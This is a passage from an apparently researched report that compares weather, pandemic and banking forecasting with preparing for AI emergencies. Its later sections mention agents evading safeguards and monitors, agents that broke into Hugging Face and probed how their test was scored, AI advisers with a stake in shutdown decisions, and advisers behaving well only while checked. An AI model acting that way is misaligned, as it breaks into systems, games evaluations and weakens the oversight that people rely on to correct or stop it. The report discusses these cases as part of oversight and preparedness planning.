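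None of the cases shows what would have happened without the decision-support capacity. Kennedy might have chosen a blockade even without RAND, and Britain might have locked down on the same day just from watching Italy.

### What better forecasts and preparedness save

Research on hurricanes comes closest to showing the value of better advice. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied every hurricane that struck the United States from 2005 to 2022. They found that forecasts led people to spend money on protection and that total damage rose significantly when a forecast was too low. This evidence is more informative than a comparison of prepared and unprepared countries, because forecasters do not choose which storms to underestimate.

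According to *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*, NBER's summary of research by Molina and Rudik, typical forecast errors fell from between 13 and 20 miles an hour before the government's improvement programme to between 9 and 13 from 2013 onwards. Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements since 2007 cut the total cost of hurricanes, including spending on protection, by 19 per cent, or an average of $2 billion per hurricane. This implies an average cost of about $10.5 billion per hurricane without the improvements (2 / 0.19). They also estimate that the benefits far exceed the annual budget for all federal weather forecasting.

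This is the best evidence from the six cases that better decision support changed an outcome. It measures the value of improving an established system whose users already knew how to respond, so it does not measure the value of building a first system for an unfamiliar hazard. The dollar figure also depends on the economists' theory of how people choose to protect themselves.

Estimates for preparedness spending in general are less useful here because they do not isolate forecasts or advice. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on disaster preparedness reduces future damage by about $15. The $13 figure in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Being Prepared for the Next Disaster Pays Off, New Study Shows* is weaker evidence still, because it combines $7 saved in 25 modelled disasters with another $6 that the Chamber describes as generally accepted.

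### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

The Global Health Security Index allows comparison across far more than six cases. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, on their health systems and international commitments, and on their "risk environment", which includes effective government and public trust. Much of this, such as hospital beds, is not decision-support capacity, so the index is only an indirect test of the value of preparation. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and its partners published the first scores in late 2019, before anyone knew how countries would fare in the pandemic.

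The United States had the highest preparedness score but a large number of deaths early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, so countries with higher scores had a slight tendency to report more deaths per million.

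The correlation between preparedness scores and death rates depended heavily on the date of the comparison. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) examined Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when better-prepared countries tended to report fewer deaths.

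Reported deaths are also a biased measure. Countries with good laboratories and records score well on the Global Health Security Index (GHSI), and they count more of their dead. They also tend to have older populations, whom COVID-19 was more likely to kill. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) found that these two factors, together with earlier outbreaks in such countries, explained much of why higher-scoring countries reported more deaths.

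*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applies the corrections one at a time, holding national income constant. Reported death rates over the first 300 days were 3 per cent higher for every 10 per cent increase on the index. They were 7 per cent lower after correcting for under-counting, and 10 per cent lower after also correcting for age. Only the last result was clear enough to suggest a real difference, and only just.

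Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal, and calculated:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American COVID-19 death rates for each age group

The correlation between preparedness and excess deaths was 0.11 before correcting for age and −0.39 afterwards. The correction divides a country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. A country with 30,000 excess deaths that would have had 20,000 at American rates has a ratio of 1.5. With national income held constant, a preparedness score ten points higher went with a ratio about 0.42 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

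Ledesma and colleagues found this relationship using excess-death estimates from the University of Washington's institute, but it vanished when they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Many countries do not register all deaths, so each estimate relies partly on a model. The institute's model uses other characteristics of a country to estimate its missing deaths, which could create part of the relationship. The alternatives rely more on reported deaths and may keep some of the bias in those reports. Three of the eight researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, although the team published the unfavourable check.

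Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used the same institute's data but reached a different conclusion in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. Across 177 countries, they examined separately the share of people infected and the share of infected people who died. After adjusting for age, income, altitude and other conditions, they found no meaningful link between either outcome and any of 12 preparedness measures. Countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections, but most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

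### Wealth, islands and vaccination

Rich countries can afford both preparedness and good health care, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores on a preparedness index had fewer excess deaths in the first two years. When the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the index mainly reflects a country's general level of development. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect harder to detect, so the result is only weak evidence that preparedness did nothing.

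Geography matters too. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in a briefing also called *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed islands separately and adjusted for income and corruption. Away from islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher. The score made no difference on islands, where average excess mortality was less than a third of that elsewhere. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* identifies seven places with fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, six of them islands. One of the six, Antigua and Barbuda, scored only 30 on the index. Being able to control its border may have helped it more than anything the index measures.

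Comparing parts of one country removes some of these differences. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) examined two other preparedness indices in the American states during 2020. At first, states with higher preparedness scores reported more deaths. Later in the year, higher scores on one of the indices were associated with lower excess mortality, but preparedness scores had no consistent relationship with mortality.

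Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, used a stronger design. They followed childhood vaccination in 191 countries from 2015 to 2022 and compared the change in countries scoring at least 57 with the change in the rest. Average coverage fell by about 0.4 percentage points in the high-scoring countries and 3.3 in the others, a gap of 2.9 points. After adjustment for income and region, the gap was 0.9 points a year.

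Following the same countries over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as geography. But the researchers chose the cut-off of 57 by testing different values until they found the lowest with a protective effect, which makes a chance result more likely. Only 22 countries passed it, and 19 of those were rich. Vaccination is also a routine service, so the study is better evidence about keeping clinics running than about making decisions in an emergency.

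Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that the indices exist to find gaps and were never meant to predict deaths. They consider preparedness necessary for a good response but no substitute for political leadership and public trust. The evidence supports the point about leadership and trust better than the claim that preparedness is necessary. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, the "risk environment" was the only category linked to lower mortality under all three estimates of excess deaths. Antigua and Barbuda's low death toll suggests that a country can do well despite large gaps in its preparations.

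The corrected studies rule out the early conclusion that preparation made the pandemic worse. They are consistent with a moderate benefit, but also with no benefit beyond what wealth and competent government provide.

### The strongest general claim

The six cases suggest that trained people can produce a usable model within weeks or a few months if they have methods to adapt and data to work with. In most of the cases, it took much longer to gain access to data that others held, build a record of scored forecasts, or agree on a rule for acting. The main exception, the bank stress test of 2009, depended on legal powers and public money that were already in place when it began. Officials who lacked a rule for acting sometimes set aside information good enough to act on. It therefore makes sense to train people and arrange data access, forecast scoring and rules for action before a crisis,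 and to leave more of the detailed modelling until people know what the crisis is.

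## Where the weather and pandemic precedents fail for AI emergencies

The case for scoring forecasts before a crisis rests mostly on evidence from hurricanes and epidemics. An AI emergency would differ from both in how often it recurs, how well anyone understands it, how people react to warnings, who holds the data, whether advisers share the faults of what they assess, and how much time there is to decide. Some of these differences mean that most of a lesson from hurricanes or epidemics no longer applies, while others are problems that epidemic forecasters and bank regulators have already faced.

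### Few past cases

Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*, counted 347 official forecasts for the Atlantic alone in one year. The National Hurricane Center publishes individual forecast errors going back to 1970. Forecasters can therefore discover a bad habit within a season, whereas a severe AI emergency may have no precedent to learn from.

Waiting to see whether a severe AI emergency happens would do little to show which forecasters are accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of such an emergency at 10 per cent a year and another puts it at 2 per cent. Ten years without one would have a probability of 35 per cent (0.90^10) under the first forecast and 82 per cent (0.98^10) under the second, so that result would favour the second by only about 2.3 to 1.

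Forecasters can instead practise on component questions that recur, such as how capable next year's models will be, how often agents escape their restrictions, and whether a new rule reduces such incidents. Forecasters can build good track records on questions about human affairs. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

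Forecasters can answer each component question well and still forecast the emergency badly, because its probability also depends on how the components are related. Suppose they know that half of a company's new models will have a dangerous ability, a fifth will try to evade safeguards, and a tenth will go undetected by monitors. If these traits are independent, 1 per cent of models will have all three (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). If every undetected model also has the other two traits, 10 per cent will.

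Skill at short-range questions is also a poor guide to whose view of the larger danger to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and participants' accuracy on them had no clear relationship to their estimates of long-term risk. Many of the 38 questions were not about AI, so the result is a reason for caution about component questions but doesn't prove they are useless.

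Cold War analysis is a closer precedent for AI emergencies, because RAND's researchers also studied an event that had never happened. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that officials treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat possible wars. Planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible and serious without first agreeing how likely each one is. As in the 1950s, the weakness of this approach is that nobody can check afterwards how well the planners did.

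### No settled theory

The equations for the motion of the atmosphere apply to every storm, including one stronger than any on record. Epidemics follow rougher laws, but researchers can still use them to estimate how fast an outbreak will grow. AI researchers have found scaling laws that relate computing power to some measures of a model's performance, but these laws do not predict when a particular ability will appear. According to Sarma and colleagues, some models of AI progress also depend on estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, which span several orders of magnitude.

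Several sets of AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. The 2022 tournament included questions on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts, including Todd's own, with what had happened by October 2026. The table gives a selection. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, Cybench of hacking tasks from professional competitions, and SWE-Bench Verified of real software bugs to fix.

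| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 | Same question | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Year in which AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
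| Survey of 421 people | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey of 421 people | Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey of 421 people | SWE-Bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey of 421 people | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

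Most of these forecasts were too cautious, and the largest errors were in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. Ten months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

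Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then far surpassing people within a single year. In a self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, though OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

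The two FrontierMath forecasts in the table show how the lack of a theory makes AI progress harder to forecast. The 421 forecasters were almost exactly right about 2025, although a new OpenAI model had already raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent around the time of the survey. Todd's forecast for 2026 was far too low. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at its faster pace since 2024 or return to the older trend, and many forecasts fell halfway between the two. A good theory of what drives AI progress would have given forecasters some reason to choose one.

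Forecasters can sometimes manage without a theory, as the success of Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows. Epidemic forecasters knew the growth laws but still missed turning points. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better across all resolved questions than a rule that extended the current trend.

DeepMind's engineers could train their cyclone model on decades of records. Forecasters need either past cases or a theory. AI forecasters can extend a trend to predict models' test scores next year, but they have no trend to extend for a first catastrophe. Finance is the nearest comparison, because economists cannot reliably predict when a banking crisis will begin either. Bank regulators get around this with stress tests, which do not require predicting the date.

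### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Publishing a hurricane's forecast track does not change its course, but a frightening epidemic projection may lead people to stay at home. Companies and governments could respond to AI forecasts more deliberately than the public does in an epidemic, and so might AI systems that can read them.

Suppose a forecasting group believes there is a 40 per cent chance that a company's agents will cause a serious accident this year. The company will add safeguards only if the published figure is above 30 per cent, and the safeguards would cut the chance to 10 per cent. The group then cannot publish a correct figure. If it publishes anything above 30 per cent, the company acts and the chance falls to 10 per cent. If it publishes 30 per cent or less, the company does nothing and the chance stays at 40 per cent.

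A more gradual response does allow a correct answer. If the company reduces the risk by half a percentage point for every point in the published forecast, then:

risk (%) = 40 − 0.5 × published forecast

If the forecasters publish a risk of 40 per cent, the company's reaction leaves the actual risk at 20 per cent. A published forecast of 26.7 per cent matches the risk that remains after the company reacts. To find that number, the forecasters have to know how the company will react as well as how dangerous its agents are.

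A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip companies adopted it as a shared timetable because any company that fell behind would lose to competitors, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a forecast that a rival is about to build a much better AI model could persuade a company to shorten its safety tests.

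A useful forecast can score badly when people react to it strategically. If an alarming forecast leads a company to prevent an accident, for example, the forecast will score badly because the accident didn't happen. Forecasters can partly avoid this by publishing two numbers, such as a 40 per cent chance of an accident without safeguards and a 10 per cent chance with them. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because they also show officials what a decision would change. Only one of the two numbers can be scored in any one case, but forecasters could check both over many companies and years.

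AI systems can adapt to how they are measured, and this difference makes the weather precedent much less useful and the pandemic precedent somewhat less useful. Finance is the closest precedent because banks have rearranged their business around whatever regulators measured. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a similar aim when they tried to learn how their test was scored.

### Data that companies keep to themselves

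National weather services exchange observations across borders every day, but the most informative evidence about AI is inside a few companies. Sarma and colleagues list internal measures of productivity, records of code changes, and analyses of how research projects progress. These data would show how much AI is speeding up AI research, which may be the best early sign of a sudden jump in ability. Outsiders rely largely on reports from the companies' researchers, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

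Even basic facts can be hard to establish. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it described its uncertainty about this as extremely wide.

Companies can also change how their models are measured. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' ability to persuade people. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of rated risks that April, and Epoch AI records the question as having no answer. OpenAI also paid for the development of FrontierMath, a math benchmark, and had access to most of its problems. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score.

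An outsider therefore cannot check an AI forecast as easily as a hurricane forecast. The pandemic precedent fits AI better, because epidemic modellers also depended on records that hospitals and health agencies controlled. Bank supervision is an even closer match to AI, because the most useful data is private and regulators have a legal right to demand much of it.

Legislators could close much of this gap by giving a public body rights over AI companies similar to those bank supervisors have over banks. But supervisors usually keep bank data secret, and if the public body did the same with AI data, its work would lack the outside scrutiny that makes hurricane forecasts easy to trust. Legislators also cannot fix the shortage of past cases.

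### Advisers that share the faults of what they assess

Weather instruments are separate from the storms they measure, but an AI adviser may have a lot in common with the system it assesses. The two may come from the same company, have been trained on much of the same text, and make the same mistakes. The adviser could also have an interest in the answer, for example if its report will help people decide whether to shut down models like it.

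*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and showed how shared mistakes distort assessments. When one model grades another without an answer key, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

For the same reason, agreement among several copies of one model is weak evidence. Suppose a model wrongly passes 10 per cent of dangerous systems as safe. If five advisers had this error rate but made their mistakes independently, the chance that all five would pass the same dangerous system would be:

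0.10^5 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Now suppose the advisers are five copies that share a blind spot covering 8 per cent of dangerous systems, and that their other errors are random. All five will wrongly pass about 8 per cent of dangerous systems, so consulting four extra copies cuts the risk of passing one from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Models from different companies are better than copies, but by less than one might hope. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

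effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2

Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this number above 1.3 (1/0.77). The result probably exaggerates the problem, because the models' errors are all measured against the same yes-or-no outcomes. Two people who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no reasoning. The three models are also old.

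Other tests avoid the first weakness. In one set of multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues analysed, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, so progress may make the problem worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

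Choosing advisers for their differences helps. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best team used four different models. Removing Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy on its own, lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant answers of 50 per cent score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The best team was picked and scored on the same 113 questions, so the exact gains are doubtful, but other work also supports the importance of variety. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which discussion improved the forecasts of mixed groups of models but not those of groups made up of one model.

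Epidemic forecasters had a similar statistical problem. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) estimated an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of models that forecast cases for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By the formula above, any number of such models would be worth at most 1.7 independent ones. The pandemic lesson about ensembles, including its limits, therefore applies to AI advisers.

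An AI adviser may have an interest in the answer it gives, whereas an epidemic model gains nothing from an outbreak. The nearest precedents are people, such as the Silicon Valley Bank managers who lowered their measured risk by changing an assumption. Using several AI advisers does not help if they all have the same interest. Investigators can instead plant known faults in a set of test cases and count how many each adviser reports. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar check against known answers for each pairing of grader and model. This check could still miss an adviser that recognises the test and behaves well only while investigators are checking it.

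People remain a partly independent check on AI, provided they do not copy its answers. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and found no clear sign that AI errors had spread to the human forecasts. This is weak evidence that they had not spread, because the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. People can also depend on AI openly. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the first draft of their report, with people directing and checking the work.

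### Less time to decide

Jamaica had almost three days' notice that Hurricane Melissa would arrive at Category 5 strength, according to ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025). Britain had six weeks between the first usable estimate of how deadly COVID-19 was and the national lockdown, but nobody knows how long officials would have in an AI emergency.

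Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. Sarma and colleagues describe a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a fast transition takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Those who expect a fast transition argue that AI could improve itself inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Others expect each advance to have visible effects before the next, or think shortages of hardware, data and new ideas would slow progress for a decade or more.

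These ranges describe how fast abilities grow, not how much time there is for any one decision. A slow transition could still include an accident that unfolds in an hour. But faster progress brings hard decisions closer together, and people do not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile negotiations and believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

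The July break-in suggests that late detection can leave no time to deliberate. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it had ended. Better forecasts would not have helped the company's managers respond sooner, because they did not know there was anything to decide.

The pandemic precedent is a good guide to speed if a transition takes months or years. If it takes minutes, hurricanes and epidemics are not useful guides, and bank runs and missile attacks are better comparisons. Officials would have no time to debate the evidence, so they would need an automatic rule, like the radar threshold RAND's analysts proposed for evacuating bombers.

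Automatic rules are safest when a false alarm does little harm. After a false alarm, the bombers could turn round and land. Shutting down an AI system that hospitals or banks rely on could do serious harm, so officials would need either a higher threshold for shutdown or a partial response, such as cutting the system's internet access while staff investigate.

### What is left of the weather and pandemic lessons

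The weather precedent still applies to questions that recur often enough for forecasts to be scored. A regulator could ask several groups to forecast the number of unauthorised actions by AI agents each quarter, compare their forecasts with a simple baseline, and learn within two or three years which groups to trust on that question. The count would have to come from records in which companies cannot quietly change what counts as an unauthorised action. Even an excellent record on these forecasts would not justify relying on the same groups to estimate the chance of a first catastrophe.

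The pandemic's lessons about data and decision thresholds apply best to AI emergencies because they do not depend on accurate long-range forecasts. Britain entered 2020 without an agreed limit on hospital demand. Officials can avoid a similar gap by deciding, before an AI emergency, which observed behaviour would justify stopping a system and who has the authority to stop it.

For the catastrophe itself, the banking and Cold War methods work better. A supervisor can assume that a company's agents have escaped their restrictions and test whether its staff could find and stop them within an hour. Nobody needs to know how likely an escape is to run this test, but the supervisor needs access to the company's systems. The investigators who studied the July break-in had that access only by invitation.

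## Building AI reasoning tools early or waiting

Officials who want AI to help them reason about an AI emergency must decide how much of that help to arrange now. AI models improve so quickly that a tool built this year may be obsolete next year, but a record of scored forecasts takes time to build.

### The case for building early

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argued that society's use of AI to find out what is true is probably path-dependent, meaning early choices limit later ones. People with poor methods for weighing evidence may keep them because they can't tell which new methods are better. Investment is also uncertain, since AI companies might work steadily on making their systems good forecasters and strategic analysts, or use them almost entirely for technical research. Finnveden can imagine both futures but admits this may only reflect his own ignorance.

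He also argues that people accept a method more readily before they know its results. Suppose a regulator and an AI company agree in January on three forecasting systems to estimate the danger of the company's next model. In June the systems give a much higher figure than the company expected. The company can object, but it has to explain why it accepted the method in January. If they only start looking for a method in June, the company will favour one that gives a low number, much as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did with their risk model. This is a good argument for choosing methods early, though the regulator and the company could do that without building anything new.

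In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring hard decisions faster than institutions can handle them, because elections, treaty negotiations and staff training take about as long as they always have. Some problems may also arrive before AI can help with them. For example, AI might disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to govern that disruption competently.

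MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting is often right. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today will add little. They recommend preparing early when a problem will arrive before capable AI does, when an opportunity will close, or when the work has a long lead time. They add that useful AI advice could matter enormously if it came even a few months sooner while events were moving very fast.

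### The case for waiting

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a series of research steps. Anyone can therefore improve a forecaster by switching to a better model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that AI models' error on its test was falling by about 0.016 points a year in 2025. A team that spent a year improving its scaffold and cut its error by 0.016 points would have gained no more than teams that switched to newer models, unless its improvements also worked with those models.

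AI systems have quickly closed the gap with expert human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the best human forecasters. On Metaculus, professionals' lead over a team of bots fell from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind, partly because general models kept improving.

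Even Finnveden expects much of the work that improves AI reasoning in the short run to stop mattering within a couple of years. One reason is that methods that exploit more computing power tend to overtake those that rely on human expertise, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. The other is that large companies have strong incentives to build many of the same abilities, and more money to spend on them.

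Automated research strengthens the case for waiting. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are already an increasingly important part of research at leading AI companies. If AI agents can soon do months of software development in days, a government could order a tool designed for a particular emergency once it has begun, instead of guessing now what officials will need.

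Early work also takes up the time of skilled people who could be securing AI systems or testing them for dangerous behaviour. A reader commenting on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* asks whether AI can reason well in fields with little data unless it learns from far fewer examples than it does now. If it can't, people trying to build wise advisers might add to the danger by first making AI more capable at everything else.

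### What stays slow when AI does the building

Forethought replies in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that computing power, trust and adoption, and ways of checking answers will still hold people back once AI can build the tools quickly.

Automated research needs a lot of computing power to run the AI researchers and their experiments. A ministry without a budget or a contract might be unable to get the tool it needs, even if someone could build it in a week. This is a reason to persuade governments, donors and AI companies to set resources aside, but not a reason to start writing the software.

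In an October 2025 talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, Elicit's chief executive suggests that helping people adopt AI reasoning tools may be the most important job. He describes a common expectation that there may be only six to 12 months between AI that speeds up its own development and AI that far surpasses people. Elicit makes AI research tools and would gain from early adoption. Finnveden is less worried about the adoption of AI forecasting. He expects AI forecasts to spread more easily than human ones did, because AI developers already measure performance in numbers and because a large advantage over human experts would give people a strong reason to switch. Governments may still be slow to adopt AI tools. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work in 2025 could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

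Checking answers is the hardest of the three to speed up. AI became good at programming partly because developers can quickly find out whether a program works. Nobody can check a forecast until the event happens or fails to happen, and a philosophical argument may never get a clear verdict. If developers train a system on the explanations people like best, it may learn to persuade people without being right. More AI labour does not supply the correct answers needed for checking. Building a tool early does not make it more trustworthy either, if nobody can tell whether its answers are right.

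### How long it takes to show that one forecaster is better

Suppose a government wants to know which of two AI forecasters is more accurate. It can compare their Brier scores, the average squared errors of their probabilities, where lower is better. Suppose also that one forecaster's true advantage is 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does, which gives:

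questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.05² = 7.84 × 16 ≈ 125

At ten resolved questions a week, the test takes about 12 weeks. If the government has only six to 12 months, that is a quarter to half of its time.

Smaller differences take much longer to detect. In October 2025 the best AI model on the Forecasting Research Institute's test was 0.02 points behind the superforecasters. With the same standard deviation, detecting that gap takes about 784 questions, or a year and a half at ten a week. At the rate of improvement the institute reported, new AI models would gain about 0.024 points in that time, so the result would already be out of date. An official choosing between two forecasters can usually ignore such a small gap, but a gap of 0.05 may matter.

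A forecasting test needs more questions when their answers depend on each other. Ten questions that all depend on one election, for example, give a government little more information than one question would. Miller found that the margin of error on one reading test was three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage. A forecasting test with the same increase would need nine times as many questions, or more than 1,100.

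AI can shorten part of the wait. Finnveden recommends developing systems that write forecasting questions and later look up the answers. If they produced 125 independent questions about the coming week, the government could finish its test in a week. But a forecast about the next six months would still take six months to check, however many AI systems worked on it.

People's forecasts also have to be collected before the outcome is known, because nobody can find out afterward what people would have predicted. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the Forecasting Research Institute for comparing new AI models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

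### Testing AI on the past

Researchers may be able to test a model's forecasts without waiting years for the outcomes. A model trained only on text from 2020 or earlier could forecast hundreds of events from 2021 to 2025 in an afternoon, and researchers could immediately score those forecasts, including ones made five years ahead.

Giving a current model an old question and telling it to ignore what happened next is easier but does not work well, because models cannot reliably tell when each thing they know dates from, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). Letting the model search for old documents can also expose it to hindsight. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which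 became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

A question can also reveal its answer. Suppose researchers in 2025 reuse the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if they already know the answer in 2025, it must be no.

Even a faint memory of the outcome distorts the score. If a forecaster with no such memory gives a 60 per cent chance to an event that then happens, the Brier score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If a vague memory pulls the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80 per cent, the score falls to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that absorbing half of the leaked information always removes three-quarters of the squared error.

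Zhang and Stadie also found that a common check for leaks is unreliable. The check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended, and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of a leak. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after the training data. Four still did better on the earlier questions, although none could have memorised the answers. Training data contains more information about the period close to its end date, so models forecast that period better even without a leak.

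Training a model only on old text is cleaner, but the existing examples are weak. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with training data that stop at the end of that year. Each has only 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. It answered 43 per cent of questions correctly on an easy science test, compared with 77 per cent for a modern model about half its size.

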